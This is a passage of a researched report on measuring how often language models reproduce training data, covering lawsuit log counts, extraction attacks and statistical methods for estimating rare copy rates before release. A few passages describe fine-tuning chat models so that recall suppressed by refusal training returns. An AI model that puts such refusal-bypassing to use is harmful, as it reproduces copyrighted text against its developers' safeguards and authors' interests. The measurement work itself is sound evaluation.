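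Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the models must have learned the long runs in earlier training. A further experiment with Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* supports this. After fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which the models had almost certainly seen before, they reproduced about as much of Atwood's text as after fine-tuning on Murakami. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, they reproduced almost no long runs. This suggests that the kind of text used for fine-tuning matters as well as the task, although the comparison used only one book.

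Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct check because Meta published both its base and chat versions. By the same five-word measure, coverage reached 92 percent in the base version and fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent in the chat version. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami's work, coverage rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Much of the text was still in the weights after refusal training had suppressed it.

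Output filters withstood fine-tuning better than refusals did. The fine-tuned Gemini still often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it would otherwise have reproduced, which lowered some of its scores. Google could filter the output because it still ran the model.

An example with Larkspur, the invented model, shows how these differences affect a gate. Suppose its developer attacks five versions with the same 10,000 training passages and the same query budget, including attempts to get past refusals:

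| Version of Larkspur | Passages recovered |
|---|---|
| Base model, no filter | 310 |
| Chat model, no filter | 15 |
| Chat model after fine-tuning, no filter | 220 |
| Chat model after fine-tuning, with filter | 40 |
| Chat product, with filter | 2 |

If the developer offers only the chat product, the relevant result is 2. If it also lets customers fine-tune Larkspur through the API, the result is 40, because any customer can create a fine-tuned version. If it publishes the weights of the chat model, the gate should use 220 instead of 15, even though nobody has fine-tuned the model yet. Publishing the base model raises the figure to 310. All five numbers are lower bounds. If someone finds a better attack on a hosted version, the developer can still add the missing passages to its filter.

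## How often copies appear in ordinary use

Few people who use a chatbot ever attack it. They ask for recipes, essays and computer code, so a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it copies when nobody is testing it. This ordinary-use rate depends on what people type as well as on what the model has memorized:

ordinary-use rate = sum, over all prompts, of (share of conversations with that prompt × chance that the reply contains a copy)

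An attack rate doesn't reflect how common the prompts are in ordinary use, because the testers choose them. Suppose Larkspur, the invented model, completes a passage from a novel half the time when someone types its opening, but only one conversation in 10 million contains that opening. This produces 0.05 copies per million conversations. Larkspur also prints a software licence in reply to one in 1,000 requests for a simple web page, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. This produces one copy per million conversations, 20 times as many, although the novel would have a far higher attack rate.

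The ordinary-use rate can also change while the weights stay the same. If schools assign the novel, more students will type lines from it.

The New York Times (2023) attached an exhibit to its complaint in which GPT-4 was prompted with text from the newspaper's own articles. One prompt consists of several sentences from a 2012 report on why Apple makes iPhones abroad. GPT-4's continuations are good evidence that it had memorized the articles, but this test is far from ordinary use, so they don't measure how often a reader would come across a copy.

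### Counting copies in real conversations

A developer with a running product can measure the rate directly. It draws a random sample of conversations, searches the replies for text from the training data, and divides the number of copies by the size of the sample.

Lawsuits in New York by five news organizations and a group of book authors against OpenAI and Microsoft have produced several estimates of how often copies appear in ordinary use. These figures come from the parties' own filings, so each side chose what to emphasize. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that the *Times* and both companies presented their arguments to the judge on September 4, 2026. The court had not yet ruled when OpenAI repeated its main figure in an October 23 brief, according to PayAuthors.

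OpenAI says its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies. A search of the same sample for the authors' 212 books found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies. OpenAI says the authors' side reviewed a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations and found 31. The two sides' opening expert reports list 68 alleged copies of news articles from 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

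Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Shawn Shan, an expert for the authors, reviewed 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, and found 24 responses with 30 words matching one of the books.

| Product | Works searched for | Conversations | Copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
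| ChatGPT | News articles | 108 million | 68 | 0.00006% |
| ChatGPT | Books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| ChatGPT | Books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |
| Copilot | Books | 8.2 million | 24 | 0.00029% |

Copilot's rate is about four times the higher of the two ChatGPT rates for books. This is weak evidence that Copilot copies more, because the experts may have used different match rules, and the choice of rule strongly affects the rate. Twelve of the 14 book copies in ChatGPT were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The usual minimum of 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, would leave only those two and cut the rate to 0.00001 percent.

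OpenAI also says that no copy amounted to more than 0.017 percent of a book. This is hard to reconcile with the 122-word copy from *A Game of Thrones*. The book would need about 718,000 words for the copy to be within that limit, and by OpenAI's own figures it has about 306,000.

The rates in the table cover only works in the lawsuits, because the experts searched for nothing else. A reply that reproduced a poem, a private email or another newspaper's article would not count. A developer choosing a rate that blocks release would have to check replies against its whole training set, and would probably find more copying.

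Even a tiny rate can mean many copies. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 24 in 20 million would produce about 1,200 copies a week of these publishers' articles alone. The real number today could be quite different, since the newest model in the case is GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

The logs also don't show how many of the copies were accidental. OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 news cases. OpenAI argues from this that nobody was misled about the text's source. The finding may also mean that many of these users had asked for the article.

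### The publishers' objections to the sample

The publishers had challenged the sample of 20 million conversations before OpenAI filed its September brief. Their July motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. It also asks the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial regurgitation of their work, or would have if OpenAI had kept the logs properly.

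By their account, OpenAI let some of the chosen conversations be deleted, lost others to a processing error, and then replaced the missing ones, about 10 percent of the sample in all. This alone is unlikely to change the count much. The true count would be 48 instead of 24 only if the roughly two million missing conversations contained copies at about 11 times the average rate.

A more serious problem is that some conversations could never have been selected. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of logs, including those that users had deleted and those from users who had turned off saving. They also say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and told them it does not control its business customers' logs. The sample therefore covers only the consumer ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI kept. Someone trying to extract an article might well prefer the API, and the sample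 can't be used to estimate how often that worked.

Redactions could also have lowered the count. OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool to protect users' privacy, and the court called the result unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides many names and web addresses, including their own. News articles contain many names, and a redaction in the middle of a copied paragraph splits one long match into two shorter ones. A search for long matches may miss both.

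Another complaint is that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. This matters for the publishers' claims about web search, but text that comes from a search engine isn't regurgitation.

The publishers also obtained an order for 78 million earlier conversations. They say that OpenAI had collected these by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to evaluate regurgitation, and that it had a further set of 10 million. Together with the sample, these total 108 million, so they are probably the larger set in the table. If so, they are some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's sample understates copying, because the rate in the larger set is about half as high for news and less than half as high for books. The comparison is rough because different experts did the counting. OpenAI had also opposed handing over the Giraffe data, arguing that it was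 unrepresentative, which makes it awkward for the company to cite the lower rate now.

The public version of the motion blacks out much of its account of OpenAI's output filter, so it is unclear how many of the 108 million conversations took place with the filter running. A count of copies made without the filter would be closer to what the model itself produces.

According to PPC Land, the publishers are not pressing their output claim against OpenAI until the court decides the sanctions motion. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the models reproduce the authors' work to users, but nearly all of that passage is redacted in the public version.

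### What to divide by

The 20 million conversations contain 95 million outputs, or nearly five per conversation. Fourteen copies equal 0.00007 percent of the number of conversations but only about 0.000015 percent of the number of outputs. Both figures are correct, but a developer that switched from the first to the second could appear to have cut copying by almost 80 percent.

Other denominators change the result far more. OpenAI (2025) said in a filing that the publishers concede that over 99.99 percent of the sample has nothing to do with their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations, and 24 copies would be at least 1.2 percent of them. This denominator could be circular, though, if a conversation counts as relevant only because it contains suspicious text.

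For an author, the natural denominator is the number of works. In the Copilot logs, Shan found at least one copy for ten of the 212 books.

| What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 book copies in ChatGPT | 95 million outputs | 0.000015% |
| 14 book copies in ChatGPT | 20 million conversations | 0.00007% |
| 24 news copies in ChatGPT | Fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations | At least 1.2% |
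| 10 books that Copilot copied | 212 books | 4.7% |

Published percentages also don't always show which denominator an expert used. OpenAI also cites the rates that the publishers' own experts found: 0.000002 percent for The Intercept, 0.000008 percent for the Center for Investigative Reporting, 0.00002 percent for Ziff Davis, and 0.00011 percent for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group. The Intercept's expert must have divided by more than 20 million, because 0.000002 percent of 20 million is less than half a conversation. The denominator was perhaps the 108 million conversations or the 95 million outputs, so The Intercept's rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.00012 percent.

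These rates also depend on how many works each publisher has. The *Times* asserts just over six million articles, so it has many more chances to appear in a conversation than a small outlet does. A low rate for a small outlet doesn't mean ChatGPT is less likely to copy any particular article from it.

Conversations are a reasonable unit for a release gate if the developer cares about how many users see a copy. But the per-conversation rate goes up when conversations get longer, even if each reply is no more likely to contain a copy. Publishing the numbers of copies, conversations and outputs lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

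### What the experts could force out

Both sides also ran attacks. OpenAI says the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works belonging to the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis. On average, it says, they recovered less than 4.4 percent of the text of each of those works. OpenAI presents this as a small yield for an extreme effort, but 2.6 percent of the *Times*' articles alone would be about 157,000, so OpenAI's upper limit still allows for a very large number of partly memorized articles.

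OpenAI's expert ran two smaller studies. In one, the expert used prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copies in over 68,000 outputs. In the other, the expert tried to extract 19 articles, one from each outlet, with over 9,400 prompts and recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average.

For the books, Shan sent about 5.3 million prompts. Many contained hundreds of words from a book and told the model to continue. According to Microsoft, fewer than 1 percent of the prompts produced a match of at least 30 words. The longest copy was a 1,899-word excerpt from *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.62 percent of the novel.

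A 30-word match appeared in 0.00029 percent of Copilot conversations. If the rate in Shan's attack was close to the 1 percent limit, it was over 3,000 times as high, mostly because people rarely paste long extracts from novels into a chatbot and ask for the next page. Users of a different product may behave differently, so the ratio shouldn't be used to convert one rate into the other for that product.

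The news results can't be compared even this loosely, because the attack results give how much of each article a model reproduced, while the log results give how many conversations contained a copy.

### Testing with harmless prompts

Researchers without access to logs can write ordinary prompts themselves. In 2024, Michael Aerni and colleagues gave harmless prompts to a range of chat models and searched a snapshot of the web for text that matched the replies. They did not have the models' training data, so they could not tell whether a match came from it. They found that licences and code were among the texts the models reproduced most.

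Barmina and colleagues avoid this problem by using open models and searching all of their training data. Their framework, PropMe, compares what a model copies in response to harmless prompts with what it copies under attack. It has five settings:

- **No prompt.** The model gets only the marker for the start of a document.
- **One common word.** The model continues from a word such as "The".
- **Everyday sentences.** Volunteers wrote these for a public collection.
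- **Sentences close to the training data.** These come from similar sources that the model has not seen.
- **Prefix attack.** The model gets the first 50 tokens of a training document.

The researchers generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each setting. Before testing, they removed any sentence that appeared whole in the training data, because using it as a prompt would have amounted to a small extraction attack. For OLMo 3 32B, they removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday English sentences.

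They tested three base models: OLMo 3, Comma, and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text. They checked DFM Decoder against both its English and Danish data, which makes four comparisons in total. The table shows the lowest and highest results of the four.

| Setting | Outputs with a copied run of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
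| Prefix attack | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The models copied much less when prompted with ordinary sentences than under attack. Surprisingly, with no prompt at all, their near-verbatim recall matched or exceeded that of the prefix attack in three of the four comparisons, although only OLMo 3's result was clearly higher. Recall was lower for DFM Decoder on its English data, because without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish.

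Most of this copied text was boilerplate. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 matches that the researchers inspected were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from old newspapers, and Comma produced page templates, licences and code. Harmless prompts can also lead to boilerplate. For instance, a sentence from an academic paper often led to an open-access licence notice.

Repetition in the training data doesn't explain all of the copying, however. When the researchers counted only runs that occur once in that data, Comma still copied in 6.6 percent of outputs without a prompt and 5.1 percent under attack.

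PropMe summarizes each comparison in a propensity score:

propensity score = rate with harmless prompts ÷ (rate with harmless prompts + rate under attack)

OLMo 3 produced a long copy in 41.4 percent of outputs without a prompt and about 9 percent under attack, so its score is 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9), or 0.82. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For everyday sentences and those close to the training data, the scores range from 0.035 to 0.22.

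The score is a poor choice for a release gate because it shows only how the two rates compare. A model that copies in 0.1 percent of ordinary outputs and 10 percent under attack scores about 0.01, and so does a model with rates of 0.001 and 0.1 percent. If the first model's developer cut its attack rate to 1 percent and left the ordinary rate alone, its score would rise to 0.09, although the model had become safer. Barmina and colleagues recommend reporting both rates alongside the score, and developers should use those rates for the gate.

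The 41.4 percent is not an estimate of what users would see, because it came from base models given an empty prompt, and nobody uses a chatbot that way. It does show that copying can exceed the rate found by a prefix attack on random training documents. The everyday sentences are closer to real use but are not a sample of it. They leave out common requests that mention a book's title or author without quoting it, and those may be more likely to produce a copy.

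The rate here also depends on whether the denominator is outputs or prompts. With everyday sentences as prompts, under 1 percent of outputs contained a long copy, but 3.3 to 7.2 percent of the prompts produced at least one long copy when tried ten times.

### Estimating the rate before release

A developer that already runs a chatbot can give a new model a sample of old prompts and search its replies for copied training data before releasing it. People may use the new model differently, but their past prompts are a better guide to ordinary use than invented ones.

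A developer without logs can divide the expected use into kinds of request, test each kind separately, and weight the results:

estimated rate = sum, over all kinds of request, of (expected share of conversations × measured rate)

Here is how this might work for Larkspur, with invented numbers:

| Kind of request | Expected share | Measured rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions and writing | 60% | 0.0005% | 0.0003% |
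| Code | 35% | 0.004% | 0.0014% |
| Questions about a named book, song or article | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

The estimate is 0.0042 percent, close to the 0.004 percent seen among Larkspur's trial users. Over half of it comes from the smallest group. If questions about named works made up 10 percent of use instead of 5, and everyday requests fell to 55 percent, the estimate would rise to about 0.0067 percent. The developer should test a range of plausible shares and put extra effort into the kinds of request that contribute most. OpenAI's study of 710 articles is a useful example for the last row, because it chose the works at random and asked about them without trying to force a copy.

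Developers can easily check shares after release, and a limited trial can reveal them earlier. Rates are harder to measure accurately because copies are so rare. At the rate OpenAI reports for news, 100,000 test conversations would contain 0.12 copies on average, and a developer would need over eight million conversations to expect ten copies. Testing ordinary prompts before release can catch a model that copies once in a few thousand conversations, but few developers could run enough tests to confirm a rate of one in a million.

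## How reliable an estimate of a very low rate can be

Suppose a developer checks 100,000 outputs from a model and finds no copies. The model may never copy, or it may copy once in a million outputs, in which case about nine in ten tests of this size would find no copies. This result can't distinguish the two cases, but it does rule out much higher rates.

### What a clean result rules out

If each output has the same probability p of containing a copy, independently of the others, the chance that n outputs contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

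p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. At any higher rate, the test would have had a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one copy. The bound isn't an estimate, since the true rate could lie anywhere between zero and 3/n.

A test that finds no copies can fail to rule out rates far above the true one. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found no copies in over 68,000 test outputs. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 divided by 68,000, or 0.0044 percent, which is about 37 times the 0.00012 percent that the same expert found in real conversations. At that lower rate, 68,000 outputs would contain 0.08 copies on average, and 92 percent of tests this size would find none. The 0.00012 percent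 is a share of conversations, and the logs contain nearly five outputs per conversation, so the bound is about 175 times the rate per output.

If a model reproduces none of a million tested passages, the number Google uses for its Gemma models, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. For the same reason, Google's zero result for VaultGemma doesn't prove that the model never reproduces its training data.

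### Testing against a limit of one in a million

To show that a model copies less than once in a million outputs, a developer needs about 3 million outputs with no copies. This test rarely passes a model that exceeds the permitted rate, but it also fails many models that are below it. A model that copies at half the permitted rate would produce 1.5 copies on average in 3 million outputs and would have only a 22 percent chance of producing none.

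A larger test that tolerates a few copies is fairer. In each row of this table, a model exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing.

| Copies allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing at 0.5 per million | Chance of passing at 0.25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 79% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 57% | 95% |

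The developer has to choose a row before testing. If the developer can retry a failed 3-million test with new prompts, a model at the limit has nearly a 10 percent chance of passing one of the two tests. With enough retries, almost any model would pass.

### Intervals for small counts

When a test does find copies, the developer can calculate a range of plausible rates. The usual shortcut is to go about two standard errors above and below the measured rate. This works badly for small counts; with two copies, the lower limit would be below zero.

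The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this problem. For 24 copies, its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain 24 or more copies only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain 24 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues use these intervals for their Wikipedia results. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 37 of 5,000 passages, a measured rate of 0.74 percent, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.0 percent.

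These are the exact intervals for some of the ChatGPT counts, in copies per million conversations:

| What the experts found | Conversations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 copies of news articles | 20 million | 1.2 | 0.8–1.8 |
| 68 alleged copies of news articles | 108 million | 0.63 | 0.49–0.80 |
| 14 copies from books | 20 million | 0.7 | 0.4–1.2 |
| 2 copies from books, over 50 tokens | 20 million | 0.1 | 0.01–0.36 |

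The last interval is the widest relative to its rate. Its upper limit is 30 times its lower limit, even though the sample contains 20 million conversations, because precision depends on the number of copies found, and this sample had only two.

The intervals for news articles barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates. The experts may have counted differently. The intervals don't account for this, because they cover only the random variation in which conversations were sampled.

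### Errors in the detector

The search for copies makes mistakes too. If r is the true rate, s is the share of real copies that the search finds, and f is the share of clean outputs that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

When copies are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate f matters. If f and the true rate r are both one in a million and the search misses nothing, the measured rate is double the true one. In 20 million conversations, such a search would produce about 20 false alarms, nearly as many as the 24 copies that OpenAI's expert reported.

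Testing the search on text that contains no copies is a poor way to show that f is so low. After 5,000 clean outputs with no false alarms, f could still be as high as 0.06 percent, or 600 per million. The conformal test has a similar limit because it would need 999,999 controls to guarantee a false-positive rate of one in a million.

Having people read every flagged output takes much less work, since there may be only a few dozen when copies are rare. The readers can discard stock phrases and quotations from the user's own prompt, although they can't always tell whether a model memorized a passage or could have predicted it without memorizing it.

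Reading the flagged outputs can't reveal copies that the search missed. If the search finds only a share s of all copies, the upper bound after a clean test of n outputs rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). If s is one half, a developer needs 6 million clean outputs instead of 3 million to rule out a rate of one in a million. A search for exact matches could plausibly miss half the copies, since Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorization when they also counted near-copies.

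A developer can estimate s by planting known copies among the outputs and counting how many the search finds. Barmina and colleagues report a perfect score for SimpleTrace on 360 queries, so by the rule of three it probably misses less than 0.9 percent of exact copies. But the queries contained no altered text, so the result doesn't show how well SimpleTrace finds near-copies. A developer who cares about near-copies should plant some with changed names, spelling and punctuation.

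### Repeated samples from one prompt

The rule of three assumes the outputs are independent. The 68,000 outputs in OpenAI's study were not, because they came from prompts about only 710 articles, or roughly 96 outputs per article. If a model has not memorized an article, prompting it about that article 96 times provides little more evidence than prompting it a few times.

Survey statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size:

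effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs per article, and ρ measures how similar those outputs are. If ρ is 0, the outputs are independent, and if it is 1, either all the outputs about an article contain a copy or none do.

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68,000 | 0.0044% |
| 0.1 | About 6,500 | 0.046% |
| 1 | 710 | 0.42% |

OpenAI's study found no copies, so we can't use it to estimate ρ and therefore can't tell which row is right. In the worst case, the result is compatible with ChatGPT readily copying 0.42 percent of the articles, or about 25,000 articles for a publisher with six million.

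Barmina and colleagues ran a prefix attack on Comma, with ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, and their results suggest that ρ can be high. The model produced the correct next 50 tokens in 2.15 percent of 9,988 outputs. If these outputs were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1.9 to 2.4 percent. The published interval, 1.35 to 3.01 percent, is nearly three times as wide.

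The published interval is wider because the researchers used a bootstrap that kept the ten outputs for each prompt together. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95 percent of the results. The width of the interval implies a ρ of about 0.8 and an effective sample size of about 1,200, so generating ten outputs per prompt added little to what one output per prompt would have shown.

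The bootstrap fails when a test finds no copies, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. Barmina and colleagues' tables include several such intervals. One comes from a test in which none of roughly 10,000 outputs was a complete copy of at least 50 tokens. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent if those outputs were independent, or 0.3 percent if only the 1,000 prompts that produced them were.

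Conversation logs can have the same problem, because one person may ask for the same article several times. If the 24 news copies in ChatGPT's logs came from six users who each received four, the plausible range would be about 0.4 to 2.6 per million instead of 0.8 to 1.8. A developer can check this by reporting the number of users with the number of copies.

### A few passages supply most of the copies

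For Comma, most of the uncertainty comes from a few prompts. Barmina and colleagues grouped the 1,000 prompts by how often the full 100-token passage occurs in the training data. The last column is calculated from their rates.

| Occurrences in the training data | Prompts | Outputs that copy the passage | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 0.9% | 39% |
| 2–9 | 36 | 1.1% | 2% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% | 59% |

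So 26 prompts supplied about 59 percent of the copies. Another random sample of 1,000 documents might easily have contained 17 or 38 such prompts, which would have made Comma's overall rate 1.7 or 2.7 percent if the rate in each group had stayed the same. The Danish results for DFM Decoder are even more lopsided. Only two of its 1,000 prompts came from passages with ten or more occurrences, but the model copied both every time, and they supplied about a fifth of the copies.

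Stratified sampling reduces this source of error. The developer divides the training passages into groups, tests each group separately, and weights the results by each group's share of the training data, which a search index of the data can provide. The estimate then no longer depends on how many repeated passages happen to be in the sample.

The developer can also test more passages from the groups where results vary most. The best number of passages to test from each group is proportional to the group's share of the data multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. If each Comma prompt either always or never produced its passage, the best split of 1,000 prompts would be about 841 for passages that occur once, 36 for those that occur two to nine times, and 123 for those that occur ten or more times. The estimate would then be about as precise as one from 1,900 randomly chosen prompts.

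The saving is useful but modest, because passages with one occurrence still account for 39 percent of Comma's copies, and stratifying by repetition doesn't make those copies easier to find. The method would help even less with OLMo 3, which copied passages with ten or more occurrences only 2.8 percent of the time. Stratifying is worth the extra work only when the groups' rates differ considerably.

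### Prompts that the test leaves out

A larger sample doesn't help if the test leaves out the kinds of prompts that cause copying. Suppose users ask for a song by its title in one percent of real conversations, and the model copies the lyrics in one of every 10,000 replies to those requests. This adds one copy per million conversations. A test with no song requests would miss this copying even if it sampled 3 billion outputs.

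Even a test on the right subjects can mislead, because small changes in wording may affect the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They did not study copying, but GPT-2's recitation of pi was similarly sensitive to the prompt.

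A developer that has no real prompts to sample should write several wordings of each request and treat those wordings as one cluster when calculating the interval. The upper bound then applies only to the kinds of requests the developer tested.

### How many samples precision takes

Finding one copy is much easier than measuring how often copies occur. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent samples needed to estimate a probability p with a relative standard error η:

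n ≥ (1 − p) ÷ (η² × p)

For small p, this is close to 1 ÷ (η² × p).

| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of one copy | Samples for 10% error | Samples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 100,000 | About 10 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 100 million | About 10 billion |

The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of copies found. Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 100 copies, however rare they are, and with 24 copies it is about 20 percent. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

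Small samples can be almost useless for estimating a very low rate. For the *Gatsby* passage that Llama 2 7B nearly copies about 1 percent of the time, the 95 percent interval after 30 samples ran from zero to over 10 percent. The estimate stabilized only after thousands of samples.

### Exact probabilities

In the standard test, a developer with access to the model's probabilities can average the exact probabilities of the test passages instead of sampling outputs. The average still depends on which passages are in the test, and this caused nearly all the uncertainty in Comma's estimate. With a ρ of about 0.8, replacing each prompt's ten outputs with an exact probability would have narrowed the interval by only about 1 percent. Testing more passages is a better use of computing time, and the developer can fit more into the same time because a single pass takes less computation than generating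 ten outputs.

Exact probabilities are also hard to use outside the standard test. When someone asks for a recipe, the reply could copy any of millions of training documents, and the developer can't calculate the probability of the model copying each one.

Beam search gives a lower bound for near-copies of a known passage, but passing a model at a release gate requires an upper bound. One version of Cooper and colleagues' method provides both by tracking the probability it discards, but they found that the upper bound was often too loose to be useful. Their standard setting is certain to keep a continuation only if its probability stays above 1 in 21 at every step. It often finds much less likely copies, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

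### Making copies more common

Importance sampling is a way of estimating a rare event by making it happen more often and then correcting for the change. To use it for copying, a developer would take these steps:

1. Create an altered version of the model that copies more often.
2. Generate k outputs from the altered version and find the copies.
3. For each copy, calculate its probability under the original model and divide by its probability under the altered one.
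4. Add up these ratios and divide by k.

In symbols,

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over copies of P(output | original model) ÷ P(output | altered model)

Suppose the original model copies once in 10,000 outputs and the altered one copies once in 10. If each copy is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model, the ratio of its original probability to its altered probability is 1/1,000. Among 500 altered outputs, the developer would find about 50 copies, and 50 × (1/1,000) ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 outputs from the original model, the developer would have a 95 percent chance of finding no copies.

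In practice the ratios vary, which reduces the saving. Angell and colleagues altered the internal activity of several chat models to make harmful answers more likely. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. They did not test the method on copying, where the altered model might be a version fine-tuned not to refuse.

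The method works only if the altered model can produce every copy that the original can. Mixing in some of the original model's probabilities ensures this, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the altered model recites many novels but hardly ever prints software licences, which the original prints fairly often. A sample of 500 outputs will probably contain no licences, so the estimate will be too low, and the developer won't be able to tell from the results. A sensible check is to compare the method's estimate with one from ordinary sampling, at a rate high enough to measure both ways.

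In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than the altered one. Their method periodically shifts computing effort towards partial outputs that seem likely, based on the model's internal activity, to lead to the rare event. They report that it is more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, but it too could miss a copy if the early part of the output gives no sign that one is coming.

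An ordinary attack cannot replace these methods because it does not weight its results to correct for how it searches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

### Estimating what the test has not seen

A developer may also want to know how much copying involves passages that have not turned up yet. I. J. Good published a method for this kind of problem in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

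chance that the next copy is of a new passage ≈ number of passages seen exactly once ÷ total number of copies

In its trial, the invented model Larkspur produced 900 copies of at least 20 tokens in a million conversations. Suppose these came from 600 different passages, 450 of which were copied only once. Dividing 450 by 900 gives an estimate that about half of future copies will come from passages that were not copied in the trial. If the developer adds all 600 passages to its output filter, the rate will therefore fall only from 0.09 to about 0.045 percent.

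If the same 900 copies had come from 30 passages, each seen at least twice, a filter containing those 30 passages would stop nearly all the copying. The measured rate is the same in both cases, but the filter is a good remedy only in the second.

The estimate covers how often unseen passages will be copied, not how many of them there are. Half of Larkspur's future copies could come from a thousand unseen passages or from a million much rarer ones. False alarms make the unseen share look too large, because a chance match usually appears only once. If a trial finds no copies, the estimate would require dividing by zero, so the developer has to use the rule of three instead.

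### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The last approach is to use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that it leads to the unwanted output. They convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the extreme values follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

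log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To predict the worst of 100,000 prompts, they find the score at which the share is 1 in 100,000 and convert it back to a probability.

In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have a p of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1 percent have a p of at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a p of about 10^-2.67, or 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 should have a p of about 10^-1.78, or 1.7 percent. An evaluator can thus predict that some users' prompts will cause a copy fairly often, even if no prompt in the test had more than a slight chance of causing one.

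Jones and colleagues tested the method on dangerous instructions and other unwanted behaviour. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output during the whole deployment, which is closer to what a developer needs to know for a release gate. With 1,000 prompts, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to show that a model is just below a limit.

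The forecasts also depend on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and the method assumes future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

Copying may be harder to extrapolate than the behaviour they studied. Comma's results came from two groups of passages, one with a rate of around 1 percent and a much smaller one with a rate of nearly 50 percent. If a group like the second made up one in 10,000 of the passages that users' prompts lead into, and the model copied those passages half the time, the group would add 50 copies per million outputs. But a test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 90 percent chance of including none of those passages. The line would then follow the scores of ordinary passages and could badly underestimate the rate.

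## What removing duplicates from the training data changes

Most of Comma's copies came from a few passages that occur ten or more times in its training data. A developer who finds this pattern can remove the duplicates and retrain, though most developers now deduplicate before training.

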